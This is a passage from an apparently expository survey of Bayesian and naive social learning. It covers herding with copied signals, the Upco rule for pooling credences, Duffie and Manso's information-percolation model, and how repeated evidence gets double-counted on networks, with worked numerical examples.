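The drop at 1/3 comes from the third person's decision. Suppose the first two people have chosen L. The prior contributes log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the log-odds, and the first person's low signal contributes −0.847. When the probability of copying is 1/3, the second low signal contributes −0.405, for a total of −0.847. A high signal would then bring the third person to exactly even odds, since it differs from the signal before it and so counts in full. With slightly less copying, the second low signal weighs more, and the third person chooses L whatever her signal, as does everyone after her. With slightly more copying, she follows her own signal, and her choice reveals it to everyone after her.

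Awaya and Krishna prove that some copying can be better than none when a signal is only slightly more reliable than the prior. If the prior is 0.6 and signals are right with probability 0.61, a wrong herd forms with probability 0.324 when signals are independent and 0.301 when 5 percent of them are copies. The copying makes the third person trust the first two slightly less, just enough that she uses her own signal.

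Correlation also changes what an outsider can conclude from a dissenting choice. If signals are independent, someone who chooses H after ten people have chosen L looks irrational. But in the example with p = 0.7, choosing H is right for a person with a high signal once the probability of copying exceeds about 0.89.

### When nobody knows the correlation

In these examples, the agents know how often signals are copies, but someone who combines two forecasts may know only how reliable each forecaster is. Suppose the prior is even, each forecaster receives a binary signal that is right with probability 0.7, and both signals are 1, so both forecasters put the probability of H at 0.7. Depending on how the signals are related, the probability that both are 1 is between 0.4 and 0.7 in state H and between 0 and 0.3 in state L. The correct combined probability of H can therefore be anywhere from 0.4/(0.4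 + 0.3) ≈ 0.57 to 1.

Ruling out negative correlation within either state narrows the range to between 0.62 and 0.89, which still extends above the 0.845 given by adding the log-likelihood ratios. The top of the range occurs when the forecasters always agree in state H but make independent errors in state L. Agreement on H is then common when H is true and rare when it is false, so it is stronger evidence for H than it would be with independent signals. The bottom occurs when the forecasters always agree in state L and are independent in state H. An observer who knows only that the two forecasts are positively correlated therefore cannot tell whether to give their agreement less or more weight than independence would imply.

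If the forecasters' correlation could take any form, a disagreement between them might prove either state. For example, if they never disagree when H is true but sometimes do when L is true, one disagreement proves L.

### Multiplying other people's credences

Philosophers have asked when one person can simply add another's stated belief to her own. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a rule that they call Upco. If two people have credences (degrees of belief) p and q in the same claim, both should move to

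pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The rule multiplies their odds, so it adds their log-odds. With a shared prior of one half, it gives the same result as when two agents in Duffie's model tell each other their beliefs. Easwaran and colleagues trace the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole.

The usual alternative is to average the two credences. If two doctors who have formed their views separately are 97 and 96 percent confident that a dose is right, averaging gives 96.5 percent. Multiplying their odds gives 99.9 percent, because the doctors are unlikely to have both made the same serious mistake. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect *synergy*. An average can never exceed the higher of the two credences, and when two people have the same credence, averaging leaves it unchanged, so their agreement does not count as further evidence.

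Upco gives the correct Bayesian answer if the listener regards a stated credence of q as q/(1 − q) times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false. If she consults several people, she must also regard their credences as independent given the truth or falsity of the claim. Easwaran and colleagues point out that she should not regard them as unconditionally independent, since one high credence is evidence for the claim and so makes other high credences more probable. They offer Upco as a shortcut for people who cannot carry out the full Bayesian calculation.

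In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) defend Upco on the ground that the order in which a person consults others should not matter. If she revises her credence in a claim and then adjusts her other beliefs, keeping their probabilities given the claim unchanged, Upco is the only standard rule for combining credences that always gives the same result whatever the order. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) also cites a 2010 result by Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

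But the rule fails when people share background knowledge, because it counts their common prior once for each person. Three friends in Southern California, where it is sunny 80 percent of the time, haven't seen a forecast, so each puts the chance of sun on Saturday at 0.8. Multiplying their odds would raise the probability to 0.985. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by removing the shared prior from each belief received, as Duffie's agents do, which leaves the friends at 0.8.

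The rule can also fail when it is applied to a proposition that the evidence bears on only indirectly. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or biased so that it lands heads two times in three, and each has separate evidence about which it is. Both put the probability of heads at 0.6. Applying the rule to heads gives 0.69, but the probability of heads cannot exceed 2/3. Their evidence is about the bias, and a credence of 0.6 in heads implies a credence of 0.6 that the coin is biased. Applying the rule to the bias raises that credence to 0.69, which raises the probability of heads to only 0.62. (Easwaran and colleagues print 0.63.) So someone who hears another person's credence also needs to know what kind of evidence produced it.

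Multiplying can still work when people share evidence. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, several friends look at the same restaurant bill and work out each person's share in their heads. If each is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the others do, their errors are independent and the rule works well. Two weather forecasters who study the same data may also make independent errors in judging what the data support, but their judgements do not provide separate evidence about the rain itself. Suppose each is 75 percent confident that the data support a 60 percent chance of rain rather than a 40 percent chance, and so puts the chance at 0.55. On learning that they agree, they should raise it to 0.58, while applying the rule directly to rain would give 0.60.

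Easwaran and colleagues leave open how to combine correlated credences. They suggest giving each person a weight, so that if five partly dependent people are as informative as three independent ones, each person's log-odds count for three fifths. But equal weights are often wrong. In the copying chain with a copying probability of 1/2, the first and last signals should each count for 0.558 in the total log-odds and every signal between them for only 0.268, because a middle signal overlaps with a neighbour on each side. If four people have three good signals and one bad one, the belief should be 0.63 when the bad signal comes last and 0.75 when it comes second. Equal weights would give the same belief in both cases, so the listener needs to know who could have copied whom.

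## What happens when agents who meet tell each other their beliefs?

Correlated beliefs are hard to combine because the listener has to know who could have copied whom. Duffie and colleagues avoid this problem with a model in which two agents who meet never have evidence in common, so they can always reach the right belief by adding their types. The remaining questions are how fast the evidence spreads and why agents would share it.

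### Why types add at every meeting

Duffie and Manso track whose signals a belief is based on. An agent's *extended encounter set* contains the people she has met, the people they had met before meeting her, and so on. Suppose Nadia, Tom, Priya and Omar each try the coffee machine once, with p = 0.7 and an even prior, and only Tom's trial goes badly. Nadia meets Tom, Priya meets Omar, and then Tom meets Priya.

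Nadia and Tom start with types of 0.847 and −0.847, so both leave their meeting with type 0. Priya and Omar both leave theirs with type 1.695. When Tom then meets Priya, both end with type 0 + 1.695 = 1.695, which corresponds to a belief of 0.845. Anyone who had seen all four trials, three good and one bad, would hold the same belief. Tom's extended encounter set now contains the other three people, but Nadia's still contains only Tom, because she talked to him before he met Priya.

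The general proof is by induction. Assume that before a meeting, each agent holds the correct belief given her own signals and those of everyone in her extended encounter set. This is true at the start, when nobody has met anyone. Now suppose two agents of types a and b meet, and the group consisting of one agent and her extended encounter set has no member in common with the other agent's group. Each works out the other's type from the stated belief. Because the two groups' signals are separate, a + b is a sufficient statistic for all of them, so both agents leave with type a + b. Each then holds the correct belief given the signals of both groups, and the same argument applies to their next meetings.

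If Priya met Omar a second time, the proof would fail, because each would add evidence they already had and so count it twice. With a continuum of agents, such repetition almost surely never occurs, because an agent's extended encounter set is always finite.

The proof also requires agents to leave out the shared prior when they add their log-odds. If the two shoppers with a prior of 0.2 counted it twice, they would be too pessimistic after one conversation, and repeated meetings would make the error far worse. In state H, the average shopper starts with log-odds of −1.047, the sum of −1.386 from the prior and 0.339 from her trial. If everybody added full log-odds, each meeting would add more copies of the prior, and the whole population would converge on certainty that the state is L. With p = 0.7, this would happen for any prior below 0.416.

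### How the distribution of types changes

Let g(x, t) be the share of agents who have type x at time t, and let λ be the average number of meetings per agent per unit of time. Then

rate of change of g(x, t) = −λ g(x, t) + λ Σ g(y, t) g(x − y, t)

where the sum runs over all types y. The first term counts the agents of type x who meet somebody and so move to a new type. The second counts the agents of some type y who meet a partner of type x − y and so arrive at x. Both partners arrive at x, which makes it tempting to double the second term, but Duffie and Manso point out that the sum already covers everyone who meets somebody.

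In state H with p = 0.7, 70 percent of agents start with a log-likelihood ratio of 0.847 and 30 percent with −0.847. If λ = 1, these shares begin to shrink at rates of 0.7 and 0.3. The shares at 1.695, 0 and −1.695 begin to grow at rates of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Gains and losses both total 1, so the population stays the same size.

Every meeting is random, but the equation contains no randomness because chance averages out exactly in a continuum of agents. Duffie and Sun (2007) justified this assumption for meetings at separate dates by constructing a suitable matching process in *Existence of Independent Random Matching*. Economists had long used the continuous-time version without a rigorous construction, until Duffie, Qiao and Sun (2025) supplied one in *Continuous Time Random Matching*. Finitely many agents cannot have fully independent partners,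 because if Nadia's partner is Tom, then Tom's partner must be Nadia.

To solve the equation, Duffie and Manso use the Fourier transform

φ(s, t) = the average over all agents of e^(isθ)

where θ is an agent's type, i is the square root of −1 and s can be any real number. The transform is useful because e^(is(a + b)) equals e^(isa) × e^(isb). When two partners' types are independent, the transform of their sum is the product of their transforms, so the complicated sum in the equation becomes a square:

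dφ/dt = −λφ + λφ²

This is a separate ordinary equation for each s. Writing G = 1/φ turns it into dG/dt = λ(G − 1), so G − 1 grows by the factor e^(λt). Converting back gives

φ(s, t) = φ(s, 0) / (e^(λt) [1 − φ(s, 0)] + φ(s, 0))

Duffie and colleagues went a step further in 2010 by expanding this fraction as a geometric series:

φ(s, t) = Σ e^(−λt) (1 − e^(−λt))^(n−1) φ(s, 0)^n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

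The power φ(s, 0)^n is the transform of the sum of n initial types drawn independently, so the series describes a mixture. At time t, a share e^(−λt)(1 − e^(−λt))^(n−1) of the agents have a type that is the sum of the original evidence of exactly n agents, themselves included. This mixture is called a *Wild sum*, after E. Wild, who published on the equation for colliding gas molecules in 1951.

The first two terms are easy to check directly. An agent still has only her own evidence if she has met nobody, which has probability e^(−λt). She has the evidence of exactly two people if she has met only one person, who had met nobody before. If they met at time u, the probability that neither had met anyone before is e^(−2λu), and the probability that she met nobody afterwards is e^(−λ(t−u)). Multiplying these two probabilities together and by λ, then integrating over u from 0 to t, gives the second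 term, e^(−λt)(1 − e^(−λt)).

With λ = 1, after one unit of time 37 percent of agents have only their own evidence, 23 percent have evidence from two people, 15 percent from three, and 25 percent from four or more. The average number of people is e^(λt), or 2.7 here, and it grows exponentially because partners pass on everything they have gathered.

### How fast the errors disappear

The Wild sum gives the exact share of agents who lean each way. The table shows these shares for state H when every agent starts with an even prior and one signal with p = 0.7, and averages one meeting per unit of time.

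| Time | Average number of people's signals | Lean towards L | Exactly undecided | Lean towards H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 18.9% | 13.2% | 67.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 6.6% | 5.4% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 97.8% |

Most agents lean the right way at the start, but the share who do is slightly lower at time 1. This happens because when an agent with a good signal first meets an agent with a bad one, both become undecided.

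Duffie and colleagues prove that the beliefs of the whole population converge to the truth exponentially at rate λ. In state H, the share of agents whose belief is below any fixed level less than 1, such as 0.5 or 0.99, eventually shrinks by a factor of about e in the time an agent takes to have one meeting on average. The share cannot shrink faster, because a fraction e^(−λt) of agents have met nobody by time t, and some of those started with misleading signals.

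The share leaning the wrong way cannot shrink more slowly than e^(−t) either. In the example, the probability that n signals together favour the wrong state is at most 0.917^n, where 0.917 is twice the square root of 0.7 × 0.3. The exact probabilities for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore have a finite sum, which is 1.875. Each term of the Wild sum has a weight of at most e^(−t), so the share leaning the wrong way is at most 1.875 e^(−t). At time 5 this bound is 1.26 percent, close to the actual 1.19 percent.

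The rate stays the same if agents meet in larger groups, as long as each agent attends the same number of meetings. This is surprising because evidence accumulates much faster in larger groups. By time 5, the average agent has the signals of about 22,000 agents when they meet in groups of three, compared with 148 when they meet in pairs. Yet about 0.4 percent of agents in groups of three still lean the wrong way. Groups of three reach any given low error rate about 1.1 units of time sooner than pairs do.

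Duffie and colleagues explain the result by saying that the agents who slow convergence are those still waiting for a first meeting. After a while most agents are very well informed, so a single meeting with one of them usually brings someone close to the truth. Larger groups do not shorten the wait for a first meeting.

This explanation is incomplete when agents meet in pairs. At time 5, agents who have met nobody make up only 17 percent of those leaning the wrong way. Many of the rest have met someone who knew little. About 69 percent of those leaning the wrong way have the signals of ten people or fewer, compared with only 6.5 percent of the whole population. The share of agents with any given small number of signals eventually shrinks at rate λ too, so the theorem still holds. When agents meet in groups of three, those who have met nobody account for about half of the errors.

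### Adding public announcements

In many markets some information also reaches everybody at once, as when a trading system publishes the prices of recent deals. Duffie, Malamud and Manso (2009) add such announcements to the model in *The Relative Contributions of Private Information Sharing and Public Information Releases*. At random times, at an average rate of η per unit of time, everyone learns the current beliefs of one or more randomly chosen agents.

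Agents who have heard the same announcement do have evidence in common, so they must count it only once, like a shared prior. Suppose an announcement has added 0.847 to everyone's type, and two agents with total types of 1.695 and 0 then meet. Their private parts, 0.847 and −0.847, cancel, so both should leave with 0.847. Adding the total types would give 1.695.

When agents learn from both meetings and public announcements, beliefs converge at rate λ + η, regardless of how many agents' beliefs each announcement reveals. Suppose λ and η are both 1, p = 0.7 and each announcement reveals one agent's belief. The probability that a given agent favors the wrong state is then 14.3 percent at time 1, 2.1 percent at time 3 and 0.07 percent at time 5.

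Announcements work much less well if agents never meet privately, because each one reveals only a belief based on an agent's original evidence, which in the example is a single signal. Each extra signal multiplies the probability of a wrong belief by about 0.917. Averaged over the random number of announcements, that probability falls at a rate of about 0.083η. Revealing ten agents' beliefs each time would raise the rate to 0.58η, still well below η. When agents also meet privately, those whose beliefs become public have usually gathered a lot of evidence already, so one late announcement can correct almost everybody.

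The rate in the theorem therefore jumps when λ rises above zero. With η = 1, it is 0.083 without private meetings and 1.01 with λ = 0.01. But the rate only describes what happens eventually. With λ = 0.01, private meetings alone would have given the average agent the signals of only 2.7 people by time 100, so announcements would remain uninformative for a long time. The bound that Duffie and colleagues use to prove the faster rate reflects this delay, because it grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

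### Why an agent would reveal her belief

So far agents have told each other the truth without being given a reason to. Duffie and Manso give them a reason by using an auction for a contract that pays 1 in state H. The lower bidder sells the contract to the other agent at the price that agent bid. Nobody outside the auction sees the bids. The buyer loses money on average but accepts this for protection against state H, as people do when they buy insurance.

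The 2007 and 2010 papers both state that each agent bids her own probability of H. This cannot be quite right, because it leaves out what the winner learns from the other bid. Suppose the prior is even, Nadia has one good signal and her rival has two. If they bid their own beliefs, Nadia bids 0.7 and her rival bids 0.845. Nadia wins and receives 0.845, but the probability of H given all three good signals is 0.927, so she loses 0.08 on average.

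The equilibrium bid is instead the belief an agent would hold if her rival's evidence were as strong as her own. An agent of type θ therefore bids the private belief of an agent of type 2θ. Nadia bids 0.845 and her rival bids 0.967. Nadia wins again, but now she receives 0.967 for a contract that costs her 0.927 on average. If her rival had type 0, he would bid 0.5 and win. Nadia would be worse off undercutting him, because she would receive 0.5 for a contract that costs her 0.7.

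The correction does not affect the rest of the model. A higher type always leads to a higher bid, so each agent can still work out the other's type exactly.

In a continuum of agents, an agent gains nothing in later auctions by misleading her rival, since she will almost surely never meet him again, or anyone who has heard from him even indirectly. Duffie and Manso acknowledge that agents in a small market would have to worry about this.

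Other work suggests that agents can learn the truth while sharing much less than their full beliefs. JafariNodeh, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2024), in *Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning*, study a network whose members share only samples from their beliefs. Someone who gives H a probability of 0.7 would name H with probability 0.7 and L otherwise. They prove that if agents also keep receiving private evidence, all beliefs still converge to the truth with probability one. In the basic percolation model, however, all the evidence is there at the start.

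### When finding people to talk to is costly

In the basic model, agents meet at a fixed rate and without effort. In *Information Percolation with Equilibrium Search Dynamics*, Duffie, Malamud and Manso (2009) let agents decide how hard to look for partners. Two agents meet at a rate proportional to the product of their efforts, so searching is useless if nobody else does it. Agents enter the market with some signals, stay for a random time, and make an estimate when they leave. Their loss is the squared error of the estimate plus a penalty for their search effort.

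The unknown is now a number drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance 1, and the signals are Gaussian too. If each signal has correlation ρ with the unknown, the variance that remains after n signals is

(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²(n − 1))

This depends only on how many signals an agent has, not on what they show, which makes the search decision easier to analyse. With binary signals, by contrast, five good trials leave a person much surer than three good and two bad.

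When ρ² = 0.2, the variance remaining after n signals is 4/(4 + n), so the first signal reduces it by 0.2 and the twentieth by only 0.007. Because each further signal is worth less, agents do best to search as hard as they can until they have enough signals, and then as little as possible. Duffie and colleagues prove that if the cost of searching is proportional to effort, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone follows such a rule with the same cutoff.

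There can be several equilibria, because the value of searching depends on what others do. Equilibria with higher cutoffs are better for everyone. An agent who searches helps the people she meets but ignores this benefit when deciding how long to go on, so agents never search too much in equilibrium. If agents can choose to make no effort, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody searches and each agent leaves with only the evidence she brought.

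A numerical example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose half of newcomers arrive with 20 signals and half with none, again with ρ² = 0.2. Agents stay for one unit of time on average and don't discount the future. They either search fully, at a cost of 0.033 per unit of time, or not at all.

In one equilibrium, agents search until they have 40 signals. At any moment, 34 percent of the population have no signals, 45 percent have 20 and the rest have 40. An agent with 20 signals finds another like her at a rate of 0.45, and the meeting lowers her remaining variance from 0.167 to 0.091. Searching is therefore worth 0.034 per unit of time to her, just above its cost. She gains almost nothing overall, but her search greatly benefits the agents with no signals who meet her.

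If every newcomer receives the same single public signal, another 20 signals would lower a well-informed agent's variance from 0.160 to 0.089, which makes searching worth only 0.032 per unit of time. She therefore stops searching, and the agents without private signals have nobody to learn from. The table gives a newcomer's expected total loss, including search costs.

| Situation | Arrives with no signals | Arrives with 20 signals | Average |
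|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody searches | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| Agents search until they have 40 signals | 0.763 | 0.166 | 0.465 |
| Public signal, nobody searches | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.480 |
| Public signal, subsidised search | 0.624 | 0.161 | 0.392 |

On average, newcomers are worse off with the public signal than when they searched without it. Duffie and colleagues prove that, when costs are proportional to effort, public signals always reduce private sharing in this sense, and use a market of the same form to argue that the net effect can be harmful. But public information helps in this market if agents can be sure of some of it and still have a reason to search, as the last row shows. In that row, a subsidy of 0.001 per unit of search time, paid for by a tax of 0.0008 on each newcomer, is enough to make well-informed agents search again.

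However, more effort does not always lead to more sharing. Duffie and colleagues construct a case in which agents with one signal search harder and sooner reach the point at which they stop searching, which leaves fewer well-informed agents for others to meet.

Souganidis, Xu and Zariphopoulou (2026), in *The microstructure of information through mean field learning interaction*, also let agents choose when to stop learning, but their agents never meet. Each agent in a continuum pays to watch a noisy signal about a binary state and stops once her belief is high or low enough. How informative the signal is depends on how many others have already stopped and what they decided. For example, the quality of a new product becomes clearer if early buyers write detailed reviews. Souganidis and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that its strategies are nearly optimal in a large finite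 population, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the population size.

Incentives to gather evidence can also disappear. In their 2012 slides, Duffie and colleagues study a market in which agents can buy signals before they trade, and some sellers meet buyers more often than others. If the busier sellers trade even more often, buyers learn faster. This gives the slower sellers more reason to buy signals, so that they don't know less than the buyers they face. But they also lower their asking prices to avoid losing sales to well-informed buyers, which makes signals less valuable to them. When there are only a few rounds of trading, the price effect is stronger, and in some cases nobody buys signals. In the version published in 2014, they report that more frequent trading leads agents to acquire more information if the market lasts long enough and the gains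 from trade are large enough.

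## What goes wrong when the same evidence is heard twice?

Duffie's agents can safely add their types because, in a continuum of agents, two people who meet never have evidence in common, but members of a family or an office often do. The same trial can then reach one person by two routes, and adding the reports counts it twice.

### One trial, two routes

Suppose Nadia tries the coffee machine once and tells Tom and Priya her belief. Each of them has also tried it once, and combines the two results. Omar, who has never tried the machine, then asks Tom and Priya for their beliefs. As before, p = 0.7 and the prior is even. Both reports contain Nadia's trial, so the log-odds that all three trials justify are

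Tom's log-odds + Priya's log-odds − Nadia's log-odds

If Omar leaves out the last term, he gives Nadia's trial twice the weight of the others.

| Whose trial went well | Tom reports | Priya reports | Belief from the three trials | Belief from plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.967 |
| Nadia and Tom | 0.845 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.845 |
| Nadia only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
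| Tom and Priya | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Plain addition makes Omar overconfident in the first two rows and wrong more often overall. Someone who saw the three trials would follow the majority and be right with probability 0.784. If Omar adds the reports and tosses a coin when he is undecided, he is right with probability 0.742, because Tom's and Priya's trials together can cancel Nadia's but never outweigh it.

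To subtract correctly, Omar has to know that Nadia spoke to both Tom and Priya first, and what she told them. Sometimes he can work out what she told them from their reports. A belief of 0.845 requires two good trials, so if Tom reports it, Nadia's trial went well. But if Tom and Priya both report 0.5, either Nadia's trial went well and theirs went badly, or the reverse, and Omar can't tell which from the reports. The combined probability of these two cases is 0.21 in both state H and state L, so his correct belief is 0.5, even though the trials themselves would justify 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

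Omar could work out Nadia's result from the change in Tom's log-odds if he had also heard Tom's belief before Tom spoke to her. He could also ask Nadia. Suppose she says 0.7, and Tom and Priya then both say 0.5. Omar should infer that Tom's and Priya's trials both went badly and lower his belief to 0.3, although nobody he spoke to reported a belief below 0.5.

*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) gives a general condition under which people who state their beliefs to their neighbours in rounds can avoid counting evidence twice. The condition is that each agent directly hears anyone whose evidence can reach them through two different neighbours. Everyone can then subtract the repeats and hold the belief justified by all the signals within reach. Some networks that don't meet this condition also work, but others do not. Suppose Omar hears Tom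 and Priya but not Nadia, while Tom listens to Nadia and one friend, and Priya listens to Nadia and a different friend. The changes in Tom's and Priya's beliefs give Omar two sums that both include Nadia's signal, so he cannot always work out the total for Nadia and the two friends.

*A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2017) proves that, under a similar condition, a Bayesian agent's log-odds are a weighted sum of her own evidence and every report she has heard. Some older reports can have negative weights, as Nadia's does in Omar's calculation.

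Careful people can still go wrong if they know only their own part of the network. Li and Tan (2016), in *Learning in Local Networks*, study agents who know their neighbours and the links among them, and behave as if nobody else existed. Each agent works out what a neighbour should believe and treats any difference from the neighbour's actual belief as new evidence. Suppose Nadia, Tom, Omar and Priya form a ring in that order, and only Nadia has tried the machine. Tom and Priya both hear about her good trial and tell Omar, who counts it as two trials. When Omar reports back, Tom recognises his own contribution but counts the copy that came through Priya as new, and Priya does the same with Tom's.

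The two copies of Nadia's trial result keep circling in opposite directions, and everyone counts each copy every time it passes. After two laps, Tom, Omar and Priya have each counted the result four times and assign H a probability of 0.967. Eventually all four become certain of whichever hypothesis the trial favoured, which is wrong with probability 0.3.

This does not happen in what Li and Tan call a social quilt, where fully connected groups join like the branches of a tree. It also does not happen if everybody knows the whole network, because agents can then correct for the repeats later.

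### Evidence that carries its source

Another remedy is to label each piece of evidence with its source. In *Dynamics of information exchange in endogenous social networks* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2014), agents pass on signals instead of beliefs, and each signal is labelled with the name of the person who received it. Tom would tell Omar that Nadia's trial and his own both went well, and Priya would tell Omar that Nadia's went well and her own went badly. Omar can then ignore the second report of Nadia's trial and add up the evidence from three trials.

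Even when labels have removed the double counting, agents can still fail to learn because they stop collecting signals too soon. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each agent starts with one equally precise Gaussian signal about an unknown number. Information moves one link further at each round of communication, and the rounds come at random times. Agents prefer to act early, and an agent who has acted collects nothing new, although she still passes on what she already has. As the society grows, the share of agents who act almost correctly approaches one if all but a negligible share could have received an ever larger number of signals by the time they would want to stop.

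In practice this requires hubs. Most agents must be a short distance from someone who hears from very many people, or from someone who speaks to very many people and is close to such a listener. In models where people repeat opinions without labeling their source, a very popular person can mislead the group, because everyone hears that person's opinion repeatedly. In this model each signal counts once, so a hub only spreads evidence faster. Agents in the same networks also learn if they report only their best estimates, because a hub hears from enough people to still gather plenty of evidence.

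In the paper's model, agents can also choose their links. Communication is free within a clique, such as a group of friends, but a link to anyone outside costs a fixed amount. Members of larger cliques have less reason to form outside links. Suppose the unknown number and the noise in each signal both have variance 1. A clique of 20 can reduce the variance of its estimate to 1/21, or about 0.048. Even perfect information from outside could reduce it by only that much, so a link that costs 0.05 isn't worth forming. The clique's estimate is then typically off by about 0.22.

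If the number of self-sufficient cliques grows in proportion to the population, learning fails in every equilibrium. If they are rare and some cliques grow without limit, those large cliques act as hubs, and sufficiently patient agents learn in every equilibrium. When all cliques stay small and agents are very patient, the result depends on the cost of links. If the cost is low, learning occurs in every equilibrium. If it is higher, there is an equilibrium with learning, in which the cliques can form a ring, each linking to the next. But there is also an equilibrium without learning, because a link to another clique is worth less if that clique has not linked to anyone else.

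### Bayesian agents who keep talking

Without labels, agents can try to identify repeated evidence by talking for longer. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must have equal beliefs if each knows the other's belief, knows that the other knows, and so on. In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described a conversation in which two people take turns stating their beliefs, revise them each time, and agree after finitely many rounds.

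Two people can agree on the wrong belief. Suppose a coffee machine is better exactly when its pump and grinder come from the same factory, and each part comes from factory A or factory B with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Nadia knows where the pump was made, and Tom knows where the grinder was made. Each gives a probability of 0.5 that the machine is better, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's probability. They agree at once and never change their probabilities, although they could work out the answer by combining what they know.

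This depends on an exact balance. If 51 percent of parts came from factory A, Nadia would say 0.51 for a pump from A and 0.49 for a pump from B, and Tom would know the answer immediately. Molavi (2013), in *Essays on Learning in Social Networks*, reports Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's general result that, except in such special cases, two people end up with the belief they would have reached by sharing the evidence itself. When their signals are independent given the state, one exchange is enough, as in Duffie's meetings.

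The problem of repeated evidence returns in larger groups. Gale and Kariv (2003) and Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (*Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, 2012) study agents on a network who act repeatedly while watching their neighbours. In the version Hazła and colleagues describe, each agent takes the best action for the current round without considering how it will affect later rounds. According to their summary of this literature, the agents eventually agree on an action, and they learn the state if the network is sufficiently connected.

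Agents may need an enormous amount of calculation to infer signals from the choices they see. With binary signals, the first round is easy, since each choice reveals the chooser's signal. In the second, an agent adds up her neighbours' log-likelihood ratios. From the third round on, she has to consider which signals could have produced the choices she has seen.

Suppose Nadia, Tom and Priya have each tried the machine once. One friend watches Nadia and Tom, and another watches Tom and Priya. The friends have no evidence of their own, and each buys unless both people she watches had bad trials. Omar sees only that both friends buy. Five of the eight possible sets of results fit what he has seen. Tom's trial went well in four of them, and in the fifth it went badly but Nadia's and Priya's went well. Omar adds up their probabilities in each state and reaches a belief of 0.70. With 50 people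 instead of three, there are about 10^15 sets of results to check.

Hazła and colleagues prove that working out the correct choice is *NP-hard*, even in the third round, so there is probably no general shortcut. A fast method for all networks would also solve thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The proof uses watchers like Omar's two friends. If all of them buy, at least one person in every watched pair must have had a good trial. Finding the size of the smallest group that includes someone from every pair is a well-known hard problem, and the proof builds networks in which the answer decides whether an observer should be almost certain of H or almost certain of L. Even a rough approximation of the observer's belief is therefore hard to compute. They prove the same for agents who state their full beliefs.

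However, the proof concerns the worst case. It relies on specially built networks and on sets of signals that almost never occur. The calculation is fast on *transitive* networks, where an agent directly watches everyone whose choices could have influenced the people she watches.

### Agents who do not subtract

Most people probably don't do such calculations. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) use *persuasion bias* to mean the failure to account for repetition in what one hears. They show that with this bias, a person's influence on a group depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate.

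Under a rule the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her belief with an average of her own and her neighbours' beliefs. Suppose Nadia talks to Tom, Priya and Omar, who do not talk to one another, and everyone gives equal weight to each belief they average. Nadia's only trial went badly, while each of the others had one good trial. Their beliefs converge to 0.54, because Nadia's initial belief gets 40 percent of the total weight and each of the others' gets 20 percent. If all four people had equal influence, their beliefs would converge to 0.60, while the four trials together justify a belief of 0.845.

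The gap between 0.60 and 0.845 comes from averaging beliefs instead of multiplying their odds. Even in a huge network where everyone has the same influence, the average belief in state H would be only 0.58 when p = 0.7. It would favour the right state, but the evidence would justify near certainty. Averaging works better for estimates of a quantity, such as the weight of an ox, because independent errors cancel. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) credits Golub and Jackson with showing that DeGroot's rule leads large networks to the truth if influence is not too unevenly spread.

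Other agents add when they should subtract. Eyster and Rabin (2010) study a queue in which each person sees everybody's earlier choices, and choices vary finely enough to reveal beliefs. Everyone wrongly thinks that the people ahead relied only on their own signals. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the signals' log-likelihood ratios, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the resulting log-odds, with an even prior. The second person correctly arrives at s₂ + s₁, but the fourth arrives at

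a₄ = s₄ + a₃ + a₂ + a₁ = s₄ + s₃ + 2s₂ + 4s₁

From the second person on, the first signal has half of the total weight, and its weight doubles with each further person. If the first few signals are misleading, the queue can become certain of the wrong state, even though every choice reveals a belief exactly.

Dasaratha and He extend this model to other networks. A signal's weight in someone's log-odds equals the number of network paths from that person back to the signal's owner. They also let each person multiply the log-odds she observes by a link weight q between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that she sees any given predecessor. With Gaussian signals, they can calculate exactly how often the queue settles on the wrong state. The table applies their formula to signals that favour the right state 70 percent of the time.

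| Link weight q | First signal's share of total weight | Accuracy equals that of someone with | Probability of a wrong consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 signals | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 signals | 12.0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 9 signals | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 21 signals | 0.8% |

In the top row, an endless queue is no more accurate than one person with three signals. Weaker links help because they make early beliefs depend less on one another, so more independent evidence gets into the consensus before it becomes firm. (In an experiment, Dasaratha and He also found that people gained less from one another on denser networks.) For the same reason, two groups that mostly watch their own members are less likely to reach a wrong consensus than two well-mixed groups with the same total link weight. But if people see only yes-or-no choices, separate groups can settle permanently on opposite answers.

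Naive agents learn the truth on some networks. Dasaratha and He prove that if late agents all have some indirect link to the early ones, learning succeeds exactly when each person's share of the total weight goes to zero. This happens if everyone sees only the person immediately ahead. There is then a single path back to each signal, so addition counts every signal once and gives the correct belief. Most common models of social networks fail the condition because early agents keep too much influence.

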